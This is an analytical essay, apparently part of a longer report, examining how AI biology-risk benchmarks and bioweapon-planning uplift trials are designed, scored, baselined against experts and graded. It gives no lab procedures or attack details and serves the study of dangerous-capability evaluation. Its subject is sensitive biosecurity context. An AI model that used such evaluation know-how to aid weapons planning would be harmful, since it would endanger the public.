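The question writers were virologists with at least one year of graduate research experience, and nearly six years on average. They submitted more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. SecureBio reports 68 contributing experts, whereas AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people who worked on the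 test, gives 57. The two figures may refer to different stages of the project.

Because of the web-search check, a beginner with a search engine would probably not have found the right answers. Ho and Berg consider the test much more informative about risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP, mainly because it targets practical know-how in virology.

The questions cover methods that could be used in both useful and harmful research. SecureBio excluded general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of material it judged too hazardous. The remaining techniques are all standard, and SecureBio stresses that the test does not measure how hazardous a model is.

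The official answers are based on agreement among a few virologists, not on repeated experiments. SecureBio suspects that models do well partly because their training text contains the views of many specialists, which makes them good at predicting what experts will agree on. It also noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the official answer. If the models were right, their scores are slightly too low.

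### Scores since 2025

OpenAI's o3 had the highest score in April 2025, at 43.8%, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 37.6%. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks scores on the test, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 48% in November 2025. In April 2026, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release and recorded 52.0%, the highest score it had seen. The best result on the full test had risen by about eight points in a year. Chan and colleagues give a higher range of 55% to 61% for May 2026, perhaps because it includes newer models or scores on only part of the test.

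Such differences are easy to overlook because several versions of the test are in use. SecureBio released a revised version in July 2026, and developers of text-only models use only the questions without images.

| Version | All questions | With images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2025 | 322 | 221 | 101 |
| Revised, July 2026 | 279 | 172 | 107 |

The revision did more than delete questions, since the number without images rose by six. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the newer version to compare 13 models that anyone can download. On the 107 text-only questions, GLM-5.2 scored highest with 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T with 55.5%. Reflection AI's own model, Beam, scored 52%. These scores can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's, because GPT-5.5 answered a different set of questions, most of them with images.

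Leaving out the images also makes the test less like practical laboratory work. Biologists often judge an experiment by what they see, such as cells under a microscope, and a text-only question replaces this with a written description. A developer who reports results only for the text-only questions leaves out more than 60% of the test, including every question that requires the model to interpret an image.

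A shorter test also gives a less certain score. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, where Meta used the original 101 text-only questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7% and Llama 4 Maverick 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The two models had been level on WMDP, an older exam, so the troubleshooting questions may reveal a difference that WMDP did not. But a lead of four points, such as GLM-5.2's over Beam, could easily disappear with another hundred similar questions.

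SecureBio gives a margin of error of only 0.3 points for GPT-5.5's score. This seems to measure how much the score varied when the model retook the same test. It cannot include the uncertainty from the choice of these 322 questions, which alone could be about five points in either direction.

### Why the scores look so low

A score of 52% is high on this test because, in the multiple-response format that SecureBio recommends, a model gets credit for a question only if it marks all of the four to ten statements correctly.

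In an invented example, a question describes a student's cells that have stopped dividing and lists five statements about possible causes and remedies, three of them true. A model gets the point if it marks only those three. If it also marks one false statement, it gets nothing, the same as a model that was wrong about all five.

Random marking earns the point only one time in 32. More generally, if a person is right about each statement with probability *p*, and the statements are independent, then

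chance of a correct answer = *p*⁵.

By this calculation, a person who is right about 74% of statements would score about 22%, roughly what the virologists scored. An expert with that score may therefore have been right about most of the statements. A score of 44%, close to o3's, corresponds to being right about 85% of statements, and GPT-5.5's 52% corresponds to about 88%. By the same calculation, o3 scored twice as high as the experts by getting 11 more statements right in every hundred.

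Scores also depend on the number of statements per question. The same person with 74% accuracy per statement would get 30% of the points on questions with four statements and 5% on questions with ten.

The real statements are unlikely to be independent, because someone who understands why an experiment failed will probably judge all of them correctly. A second person who fully understands one problem in five and guesses at the rest would be right about only 60% of statements but would also score about 22%. The first person's advice is mostly sound but usually contains a mistake, while the second's is excellent on a few problems and useless on the others. The score doesn't reflect this difference, which would matter a great deal to a beginner who can't check the advice.

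All-or-nothing scoring makes sense because a single wrong instruction can ruin an experiment, but it treats every mistake as equally serious. A model that marks a harmless extra precaution as necessary gets no credit for the question, just as it would for a fatal error.

### The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test

Because the Virology Capabilities Test avoids the most sensitive material, SecureBio built a second test modeled on it, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. This test covers laboratory work with pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially worrying if misused. SecureBio keeps the questions private. The version that Reflection AI used has 100 multiple-response questions, none with images.

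Models do somewhat better on it than on the virology test. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%, and the 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 48.3% and 61%. A typical expert answering questions in their own field scored about 31%. In an earlier comparison, Meta's four models scored between 31.2% and 48.1%, so the best of them did about as well as the weakest model in Reflection AI's comparison.

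Meta's four models ranked in the same order on both SecureBio tests. We would expect this if both tests measured skill in laboratory troubleshooting, but also if they measured a general ability to reason through difficult questions. The second test may also be losing its ability to separate strong models, since Reflection AI's top five scored within one percentage point of each other, though still far from full marks.

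Refusals make the results harder to interpret, because models are often trained not to discuss dangerous pathogens. SecureBio found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered.

Suppose a model refuses 35 questions out of 100 and gets 45 of the other 65 right. If refusals count as wrong answers, it scores 45%, which understates its knowledge. If refusals are excluded, it scores 69%, which may be too high if it refused the harder questions. To find out what a model can do, a developer therefore needs a version that answers nearly everything. GPT-5.5 refused 0.1% of the questions when SecureBio tested it with OpenAI's biological content filter turned off. Reflection AI counted refusals on this test as wrong and did not report them separately, so some of its scores may be too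 low.

### Taking the options away

In both SecureBio tests, the model still chooses from a list of statements. OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA gives some idea of how much a list helps, because the model has to work out how to correct the spoiled protocol without one.

AI Frontiers reports that o3 scored 78% on multiple-choice ProtocolQA, close to the experts' average of 79%. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results without the options, where o3 was again the best model but scored below the median expert's 42%. Removing the options therefore seems to have lowered o3's score by at least 36 percentage points.

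Lucky guesses explain only a small part of this. If each question had four options, a model that scored 78% would still have scored about 71% without lucky guesses. The options probably help more by narrowing the search. A protocol may have dozens of steps, any of which could be at fault, and four possible corrections point to only a few of them. Recognising a good remedy is also easier than thinking of one.

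The typical expert's score also fell by about 37 points, so the answer options may help people as much as they help models. This comparison is rough, because the experts were probably different people and one figure is an average and the other a median. It still suggests that multiple-choice scores greatly overstate how often people or models would find the fault unaided.

Ho and Berg note that models found SecureBio's virology questions harder in multiple-response form than in open-answer form. An open answer can earn credit by naming the main problem, whereas a multiple-response answer must be right about every statement. Comparing scores from different tests therefore requires knowing their formats. For example, OpenAI tested models on 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio and reported an average human score of 40%, nearly twice the figure for the Virology Capabilities Test.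 OpenAI lists the set as multiple-choice, so more lenient marking may account for much of the difference.

OpenAI also built TroubleshootingBench, a test meant to keep models from relying on their memory of published protocols. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves, and changed at least several steps if a procedure came from a publication. They wrote three questions about each procedure, in which someone makes a subtle or realistic mistake and the experiment fails. All the models OpenAI tested scored below 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

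This test's unpublished procedures, realistic mistakes and short answers make it closer to bench work than the other written tests, and the models looked weaker on it. The results show that a model could beat virologists on one troubleshooting test and fall short of good experts on another. But they date from August 2025, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so the results are not a guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

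### What a written problem leaves out

In even the best of these questions, a specialist has already noticed the failure and picked out the facts that might matter. A beginner whose cells are dying may have recorded none of those facts, or thirty details without knowing which one is important. They may also keep working for a week with cells that an experienced person would have thrown away at a glance.

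A good adviser would respond to a vague description by asking questions, but the tests give the model no chance to do so, because each test question must already contain everything needed to answer it. As a guide to real use, the scores could be too high if the model would give confident advice based on a poor description, or too low if it would ask for a photograph and another measurement and then find the answer.

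The tests also stop after one answer. In a laboratory, the person tries the remedy, waits hours or days and often gets another unclear result. Suppose a project runs into four separate problems and a model diagnoses each correctly 52% of the time. With one attempt at each problem, the chance of getting through all four is about 7%. With three independent attempts at each, it rises to about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that has misunderstood a problem may keep suggesting variations on the same idea. Still, the practical value of a given score depends heavily on whether the person can see that a remedy has failed and has enough time and material to try again, and the tests cover neither.

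SecureBio has a serious reply to the complaint that its questions assume too much expertise. It concedes that a person needs some familiarity with the subject to ask a detailed troubleshooting question, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can take a person to the point of getting stuck. The test focuses on problems that virologists think a person is most likely to fail to solve without experienced guidance. The virologist who wrote the announcement recalls showing colleagues pictures and notebook pages during a doctorate, and says the test simulates exactly this experience. If beginners most lack the ability to diagnose problems, a model that can do this for them could matter even if it does nothing else.

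SecureBio asked some of the virologists who took part whether a model that matched their performance would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains. None of them was using a language model at work at the time, so their answers were predictions.

A commentary in AI Frontiers goes considerably further, treating the scores as a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability and concluding that publicly available models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude". It argues that only a few hundred virologists from leading programmes used to have the relevant skills, and that models make those skills available to hundreds of millions of people. This assumes that everyone who can use a model has the skill the model showed on the test. A doctoral student who asks a colleague for advice already knows what a healthy culture looks like and can carry out the suggestion,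 but most of those hundreds of millions of people lack that knowledge and ability.

SecureBio's comparison with a doctoral student therefore supports the narrower claim that a model could help someone who already has some laboratory training. A complete beginner would probably struggle first with routine techniques, which the Virology Capabilities Test deliberately excludes. SecureBio covers these in its Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which has 200 written questions. Models also do well on this test. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2%, and the models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 43.2% and 59.3%, while a typical expert scored about 33%.

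Together, the tests cover the subject matter of laboratory troubleshooting fairly well, and the second premise is much stronger for them than for WMDP. Their main limitation is that specialists write the problems. A model that can diagnose a failure from a specialist's description may not be able to diagnose it from a beginner's, and a higher score on the same questions would not show whether it can.

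## Comparing models with human experts

A score of 52% on a difficult test means little by itself, so developers often compare it with human experts' scores. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and roughly level with them on three more.

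The meaning of "better than the experts" depends on how the testers obtained the experts' score. The third premise of the argument from score to risk is partly about this.

### How testers make a baseline

Testers first decide who counts as an expert. OpenAI usually requires a doctorate in a relevant field and at least a year in a wet lab. A recent doctoral graduate and someone who has run a laboratory for twenty years would both qualify, and we expect them to differ a great deal in skill.

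Test designers decide which questions each person gets. SecureBio gave each virologist questions matched to the areas of expertise they claimed, which favours the experts because few virologists know every method in the field. In contrast, the questions in SecureBio's World-Class Biology test require knowledge that only a few specialists have. Reflection AI reports that biologists with doctorates averaged less than 14% on this test, while the best model it compared scored 47.9%. Most of those biologists were probably answering outside their own specialities, so the gap partly reflects the model's breadth of knowledge.

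On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored 43.8% and the virologists averaged 22.1%, but these scores are hard to compare directly because o3 was scored on every question and each virologist only on questions matched to them. SecureBio therefore also compared o3 with each virologist on that person's questions, and o3 did better than 94% of the virologists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33.6% on the whole test, did better than 75%. About a quarter of the virologists therefore did at least as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on their own questions, even though its overall score was well above the virologists' average.

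Some of those virologists may just have been lucky. A person with a 22% chance of answering each question correctly will get at least four out of ten right about one time in six.

Working conditions also affect the experts' scores. The virologists could use the internet, as Ho and Berg point out, so the test did not measure only what they remembered. SecureBio's announcement does not state how long they had or what it paid them. An expert who earns a flat fee may settle for the first plausible answer, but might spend an hour reading papers if correct answers earned a bonus.

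*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, calls on developers to publish the number of experts who took part, their qualifications, the resources they had and how they were recruited. It also calls on developers to explain why if they summarise the experts' scores differently from the model's.

Without these details, readers can't tell why two baselines differ. For example, OpenAI cites an expert baseline of 70% for the science exam GPQA, while R&D World gives 81.3% for GPQA Diamond, a subset of it. The difference may come from the selection of questions or from testing different experts. A model that scored 75% would be above the first baseline but below the second.

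### Virologists at 22.1% and at 40%

The same problem arises with the two human averages for virology troubleshooting, SecureBio's 22.1% and the 40% that OpenAI reports for its set of 350 questions.

The two sets of questions are closely related. In the OpenAI study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe SecureBio's published test as an updated version of the one OpenAI had been using. Reed and colleagues say the early version had a slightly different set of questions.

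The format changed much more. For its report on o3, OpenAI had the model choose a single correct answer, whereas SecureBio's virologists answered in the multiple-response format. Reed and colleagues compare the scores of two models in both formats:

| | One correct answer | Multiple-response |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |
| Human average | 40% | 22.1% |

The stricter format lowered the models' scores by 15 and 24 points, so it could easily have lowered people's scores by 18. Some evidence also suggests that the choice of questions matters less than the format. Reflection AI reports an expert score of 21.1% on the text-only questions of the 2026 revision. These questions were different and had no images, but the format was the same, and the experts' score was nearly the same as before.

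Lucky guesses might account for much of the gap. If each single-answer question had four options, correcting for guesses would lower the human score from 40% to 20% and o3's from 59% to 45%, close to their scores in the stricter format. The match could be a coincidence, because OpenAI does not state the number of options. The same correction gives o1 45%, ten points above its score in the stricter format.

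Format is therefore the most likely explanation, but this is unconfirmed because none of the published sources gives the same people's scores in both formats. OpenAI also does not state who produced the 40%, or whether they answered questions in their own specialities.

o3 beats the human average in either format, so that conclusion does not depend on the explanation. The size of its lead does. o3 scored twice as high as the virologists in the strict format but only about one and a half times as high in the easier one. Anyone who compared its 59% with the 22.1% would get a ratio of more than two and a half, purely by mixing formats. Reed and colleagues' own chart for Gemini contains a mismatch of this kind, which they acknowledge in the caption.

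### The typical expert, the best fifth and the consensus

Testers also have to turn many people's scores into one number. For the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, OpenAI reports a "consensus" baseline of 54% as well as the 19 scientists' median of 42%. A model that scored 48% would outscore the typical scientist but fall below the consensus baseline.

It is unclear what the 54% means. For a multiple-choice test, Wallace and colleagues define the consensus as the answer that the most experts chose. That definition is hard to apply to written answers because two people can describe the same remedy in different words. They in fact label the 54% as the 80th percentile, the score that separates the best fifth of experts from the rest. OpenAI published both documents in August 2025.

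A model has to beat the pooled judgement of 19 scientists if the label "consensus" is right, but roughly the fourth- or fifth-best of them if "80th percentile" is right.

OpenAI has published all three kinds of baseline for another test, a multiple-choice set on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The median expert scored 57%, the 80th percentile was 63% and the consensus was 80%. In its o1 system card, OpenAI reported that every model it tested beat the median and none beat the consensus, so whether the models outperformed the experts depends on which baseline is used.

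A high percentile from a small group is also unstable. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's test based on unpublished procedures, 12 experts answered one question about each of 52 procedures. Their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, depends mainly on the third- and fourth-best people. If OpenAI had recruited one more very good troubleshooter, it could have been noticeably higher.

The difference between 57% and 80% gives a rough idea of how much experts gain by pooling their knowledge. If they make different mistakes, the right answer tends to get the most votes. Wallace and colleagues had a model answer each question on this test many times and took its most common answer, but the score did not improve. The model probably repeats the same mistakes, while experts have worked in different laboratories and have different gaps in their knowledge.

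### When the answer key may be wrong

If specialists score only 22.1% in their own fields, the questions may be very hard, or the specialists may have good reasons to disagree with the answer key, which specialists also wrote.

Even a few errors in the answer key matter under all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose each question has five statements and the writers label 3% of all statements wrongly. About 14% of the questions would then contain at least one error (1 − 0.97⁵), so a virologist who knew everything would score about 86%.

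But errors in the answer key can't explain most of the experts' low scores. A perfect virologist would score 22.1% only if the question writers had mislabeled about a quarter of all statements. With that many errors, GPT-5.5 could hardly have matched the official answers to 52% of the questions unless it had learned the same errors.

Models could have learned some of the same errors that are in SecureBio's answer key, if both the key and the models' training text reflect what most virologists believe. Suppose most virologists who publish advice on a certain failure attribute it to old reagents, but one virologist has found through repeated experiments that the cause is temperature. If the key follows the published advice, her answer would be marked wrong, while a model that repeats the advice would get the point. The test would then reward knowing what virologists usually say, even where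 they are mistaken.

The few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the answer key are worth rechecking, but this would not catch errors that the models share with the question writers. A 22-point gap between o3 and the virologists would probably require many shared errors, so these errors are more likely to have widened o3's lead than to have created it.

The most informative way to check an answer key is to have other specialists answer the questions without seeing the official answers. Showing them the answers and asking whether they accept them is easier, but people may approve an answer they would not have given themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* describes at least two rounds of expert review for the test and at least 90% agreement, based on either a verifiable answer or strong expert consensus. A verifiable answer is better evidence than consensus, because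 experts can agree and still be wrong.

Experts' votes can also help identify doubtful official answers. On OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, the consensus score of 80% means that the most popular expert answer differed from the official one on about a fifth of the questions. If every expert independently had a 57% chance of choosing the official answer to each four-option question, the most popular answer among twenty experts would match it about 98% of the time. Unless the group was very small, many experts must therefore have chosen the same answer that the key marks as wrong. Some of these questions may mislead most specialists, but others may have an incorrect official answer.

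Removing every contested question would make the answer key more reliable, but it would also make the test easier. Some of the removed questions would be ones that most specialists get wrong and a few get right, and these may best identify exceptional skill. The surest way to resolve a dispute over an answer is to run the experiment, which could take weeks for a single question.

### Beating experts on questions and at work

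Virologists average 22.1% on this test, but they make experiments work as part of their jobs, so their scores must underestimate what they can do in a laboratory. There, they have several advantages that the test removes.

Human experts can ask other people for help. As a doctoral student, SecureBio's virologist consulted colleagues who had spent between two and twenty years on variations of a single technique. The test compares a model with one virologist who has a web browser. A virologist with a few knowledgeable colleagues might do much better, as the consensus score on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test suggests.

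Experts can also repeat an experiment. A virologist who suspects two possible causes can change one condition, keep the other the same and see what happens. A wrong first guess might only delay her work by a few days, whereas on the test it would make her get the question wrong.

A virologist working with her own samples knows how the cells looked last week and which batch of medium she used, and she can put the dish back under the microscope to check. A test question provides at most one image and the details its writer thought relevant. The virologist and the model both get this information, so the comparison is fair as an exam, but it removes an advantage that only the virologist would have at work.

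SecureBio's baseline includes only virologists' answers, so it cannot show whether those with higher scores also have more success in the laboratory. If that relationship were weak even among trained virologists, a model's high score would be poor evidence that its advice improves laboratory work.

Outside the test, a model has some advantages over a human expert, because it covers every speciality and a user can question it at any hour for as long as they like. Even a model somewhat worse than a typical virologist could be the best adviser available to the lone novice in many threat models, who has no expert colleague to ask.

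## Expert grading of written plans and protocols

An experimenter has to choose a method, order the steps and make sure that each stage produces what the next one needs. Graded plans test this, unlike separate questions. In an uplift trial, some people write a plan with a model and others with only the internet, and specialists grade the plans. The third premise of the argument from score to risk holds only if these grades show which plans would work.

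### The first two trials

In both the OpenAI and RAND trials that Peppin and colleagues reviewed, experts graded written work. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students did five written tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to release. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. A virologist graded the answers on ten-point scales without knowing who had used the model. The accuracy grade depended on whether an answer included the key steps, and the completeness grade on whether it included the practical details needed to carry them out.

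| Average gain with GPT-4 | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant had it been the only comparison. The experts' larger gain may not be due to their expertise, because they used a research version of GPT-4 that answered every question, while the students had the public version and lost time to refusals.

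*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND trial in which twelve teams of three spent up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks planning biological attacks. Three teams worked on each of four invented scenarios. One of the three had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models. Four biology specialists and four security specialists graded the plans on a nine-point scale, and the researchers combined the grades into a single viability score. The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

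A trial with only four control plans can't show that the models were useless. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the models could have improved plans by most of a point or made them worse by more than one. One internet-only team, a quarter of the control group, spent the first page of its plan disputing its scenario and received the lowest score of the four. Both models appeared to help in that scenario. The teams using one of the models also complained that it refused so many detailed questions that they went back to Google.

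### Newer trials

Anthropic has used similar trials to help decide which safeguards its models need. In its 2025 trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures in a comparison of earlier studies and gives the size of each group as eight to ten. In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had doctorates. Those with a model earned 64% of the available marks on average, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. The graders found too many problems in even the best plans to consider them fully viable.

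The largest trial found less benefit from using a model. Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had 527 people write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant university-level course but had not finished a degree in the subject. On the first day, 90 of them wrote a plan without a model and 49 wrote one with an unreleased model. On the second day, 45 of the 90 revised their plans with the model's help. This design separates help with writing a first draft from help with improving one, since a model might be good at only one of these.

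The researchers decided in advance what would count as material uplift. The model had to raise at least one of the grades by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. It did not meet this standard in biology. The rule is strict because a model that greatly helped people start a plan but added little to an existing one would fail. The 10% threshold is also a matter of judgement. The experts' gain of 0.88 in OpenAI's trial would have fallen just short, at 9.8% of the distance from 1 to 10.

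Graders judged that the model's scientific instruction matched or exceeded an expert's in 19% of the biology cases they rated. This is compatible with the finding of no material uplift, because the participants may have found equally good explanations online or not used the model's.

Reflection AI ran a much smaller trial before it released its Beam model. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam, and the other ten used Kimi K3, a competing model that anyone can download. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

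Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support this, because no group worked without a model. The many scores of zero do suggest that most novices got very little usable help in five hours. One of the ten novices scored 56, but with so small a sample, the true share of novices who can get that far could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%. That share matters more than the average score for threat models that focus on rare individuals.

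### Grading a plan that nobody carries out

Nobody can test a plan for an attack, so a grade is a specialist's prediction of whether the plan would work. Gupta and colleagues call this an irreducible limit of such research. Specialists may be good at spotting steps they know to be wrong, but an experiment can also fail for reasons that nobody wrote down. They might also reject an unusual method that would have worked.

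A plan graded with partial credit can score highly despite a fatal error. Suppose a plan for making an enzyme in yeast has eight stages that count equally. If seven stages score 10 out of 10 and the eighth scores 0 because it kills the yeast, the plan averages 8.75 but produces no enzyme. A plan with small, repairable faults in every stage might average only 7 and be far more useful.

OpenAI reduced this problem by giving no marks for later steps in a section if the person had missed a necessary earlier one. It recognised that in principle only a full 10 for accuracy meant success, but it set the threshold for concern at 8 because scores close to 10 could matter too. Reflection AI based 20% of the score on how far a plan progressed through the stages in order and 80% on 14 separate criteria, so a plan that failed at the start could still earn a good deal of credit for later stages.

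Mouton and colleagues combined the biological grade *b* and the operational grade *o* by taking their geometric mean:

viability = √(*b* × *o*).

The geometric mean of the biology and operations grades penalises a plan that is strong in one and weak in the other. One team's plan received 1.25 for biology, where 1 means entirely unworkable, and 4.50 for operations. Its geometric mean is 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88. But 2.37 was still higher than the score of another team whose biology grade was 2.25, so a plan with nearly unworkable biology could outrank one with better biology because of its operations grade.

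Gupta and colleagues told graders to judge each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded. This makes it easier to see where a model helps, but good grades for the later stages are not evidence that anyone could reach them. The graders therefore also estimated the chance that the whole plan would succeed, and their estimates differed greatly by profession. For the biology plans written or revised with the model, technical experts put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6% on average, and specialists in terrorism and security put it at 19.6%.

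The security specialists may have assumed that the science would work, while the scientists may have known better where it would fail. Historical evidence fits the lower estimate better, since none of 89 biological plots in the database that Gupta and colleagues used caused 100 or more casualties. The researchers set their threshold for concern at 4% and compared it with the lower estimate. If they had used the higher estimate or the average, the model would have exceeded the threshold with the same plans.

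### Agreement between graders

When two specialists disagree about whether a plan would work, at least one of them is wrong, and the plan's grade depends too much on who read it.

The percentage of plans on which graders agree can be misleading. Suppose two specialists each read the same 100 plans and each pass 20 of them. They agree on 80 plans:

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
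| **First grader passes** | 10 | 10 |
| **First grader fails** | 10 | 70 |

Agreement of 80% sounds good, but most plans are bad and both graders fail most of them, so they would often agree by luck. If each passed 20% of the plans at random, both would pass a given plan 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both would fail it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), which makes 68% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the graders achieved:

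κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The low value reflects disagreement about the workable plans, which are the ones that matter for risk. When one grader considers a plan workable, the other agrees only half the time.

The trials dealt with disagreement in different ways:

| Trial | Graders for each plan | What happened when they disagreed |
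|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One specialist, then checks by a second specialist and a model | Not described |
| Mouton and colleagues | Eight specialists for nearly all plans | Discussion, then final scores |
| Gupta and colleagues | Two technical and two operational specialists | Up to two more graders if scores were far apart |
| Reflection AI | One specialist | Could not arise |

Neither OpenAI nor Gupta and colleagues published a kappa or a similar measure of agreement between graders, and Reflection AI could not calculate one because it had only one grader. Such a figure from OpenAI's trial would be hard to interpret because the second specialist confirmed the first one's grades instead of grading independently.

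In the Amazon trial, a further specialist graded a plan if two estimates of its chance of success differed by at least 30 percentage points. That rule works poorly when most estimates are low. One expert could give a plan a 1% chance and another 25%, a 25-fold difference in estimated risk, and no further specialist would grade it.

Mouton and colleagues had their graders meet for two days. For each plan, the grader who had given the lowest score explained it first, then the grader who had given the highest, and everyone then gave a final score. This lets a specialist point out a flaw the others missed, but the final grades are no longer independent. The meeting lowered scores by more than half a point on average, over twice the measured difference between teams with and without a model.

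The highest score in the exercise may be partly due to how the plan was graded. A team added late, made up of people skilled at getting answers out of language models, scored 5.24, but only four specialists graded its plan, without the formal discussion. If discussion had lowered its score by the average amount, the plan would have ranked second, behind one that scored 5.11. The researchers concluded that the team did well because it had read the scientific literature carefully, not because of the model.

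Random grading errors tend to make uplift look smaller. Suppose 30 of 100 plans written with a model would work, compared with 10 of 100 written without one. If graders recognise half of the workable plans and mistakenly pass a tenth of the others, they will pass 22 plans from the first group and 14 from the second. A threefold advantage then looks about 1.6-fold. A finding of no significant uplift may therefore partly reflect unreliable grading, especially in a small trial.

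### Why ratios mislead

Anthropic expressed its results as multiples of the control group's score, which makes them hard to compare. Ho and Berg point out that in its trial for Claude Opus 4, the control group scored 25% and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that, or 125%. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, but if the maximum was 100%, no model could have crossed the threshold.

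Anthropic also gave the threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Ho and Berg inferred that this is probably the difference between the two scores divided by the higher one. For scores of 125% and 25%, that is 100 / 125 = 0.8. If so, the second threshold restates the first (1 − 1/5 = 0.8) and adds no separate check.

On the same baseline, a ratio of 2.53 means that people with Claude Opus 4 scored about 63%. People with Claude Mythos Preview scored almost the same, 64%, but the control group in that trial scored 37%, so the ratio was only 1.7. A more skilled control group can therefore lower the ratio even if the model gives people just as high a score. With a control score of 37%, even perfect plans would give a ratio of only 2.7. The two trials had different participants and may have had different grading, so they can't show which model helps more.

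Ratios between scores are least reliable when the lower score is near zero. In Reflection AI's trial, people with Kimi K3 scored on average more than sixteen times as high as people with Beam. But one of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored 56, and the other nine averaged about 1.1, less than three times Beam's average of 0.4. Both averages are so low on what appears to be a 100-point scale that the difference has little practical meaning. Reflection AI published every participant's score in a chart, so readers can easily see the outlier and how low the other scores were.

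### Language models as graders

Specialists are expensive, so developers increasingly use language models for some of the grading. OpenAI used one only as a third check on two human experts. Reflection AI used a jury of three models for several of its other biology tests. These models mark answers against a written rubric and can process thousands a day.

A model that grades by following a rubric closely will repeat the rubric's mistakes. Suppose the rubric for a failed cell culture lists two acceptable remedies and someone proposes a third that would work equally well. An experienced biologist may give credit for it, but a model that follows the list will not. Adding more models to the jury doesn't help if they all use the same list. Something similar may have happened in one of Reflection AI's computer-based design tasks, where Beam often chose approaches that the rubric did not cover and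 received little or no credit. Nobody tested those approaches in a laboratory, so the scores alone can't show whether they were bad.

All three models on the jury, one of them in a compressed version, were also among the 13 models Reflection AI compared, so they helped to mark their own answers. This could favour them if models tend to rate their own reasoning favourably, although two jurors could outvote the third where the majority decided.

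Gupta and colleagues suggest that models could give preliminary grades for humans to check, provided researchers first compare the results with grading done entirely by humans. That comparison would show whether a model grades like the specialists, but not whether the specialists are right about which plans work.

### Secret rubrics

A detailed rubric for an attack plan lists what the plan must contain, so publishing it could help an attacker. OpenAI withheld its rubrics for this reason, and Anthropic did not publish the one for Claude Opus 4. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the criteria cover the difficult parts of the work, or whether a plan can earn most of its marks on the easy parts.

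Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is justified but doubt that it explains everything companies leave out. Publishing the range of possible scores, or how hard the testers tried to get the model to perform its best, would not help anyone make a weapon. They also note that companies may have an incentive to under-report dangerous capabilities, because a worrying result can bring extra safety work and delays. They write that, for now, readers mostly have to take the companies' results on trust.

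A company could publish much of its grading method, along with a measure of agreement between graders, without revealing anything about how to handle a pathogen. Mouton and colleagues published the meaning of every point on their nine-point scale, and Gupta and colleagues published their grading categories, their decision rule and part of the instructions to graders. Neither published a checklist of technical steps.

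Secrecy can also change what a test measures. Nemesys Insights, which built the rubric for Reflection AI, deliberately left out several key criteria so that the document would not be dangerous if it leaked. This precaution is reasonable, but it means that a plan could lack something essential and still get a perfect score. Giving the full rubric to a few trusted graders would avoid this problem but make any leak more serious.

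The group of people who design these trials is also small. Nemesys worked on both the Amazon and the Beam trials, and Gryphon Scientific worked on several earlier ones. This overlap is hard to avoid because few specialists know both biology and weapons. But if one contractor misjudges what makes a plan workable, that mistake can affect several companies' results.

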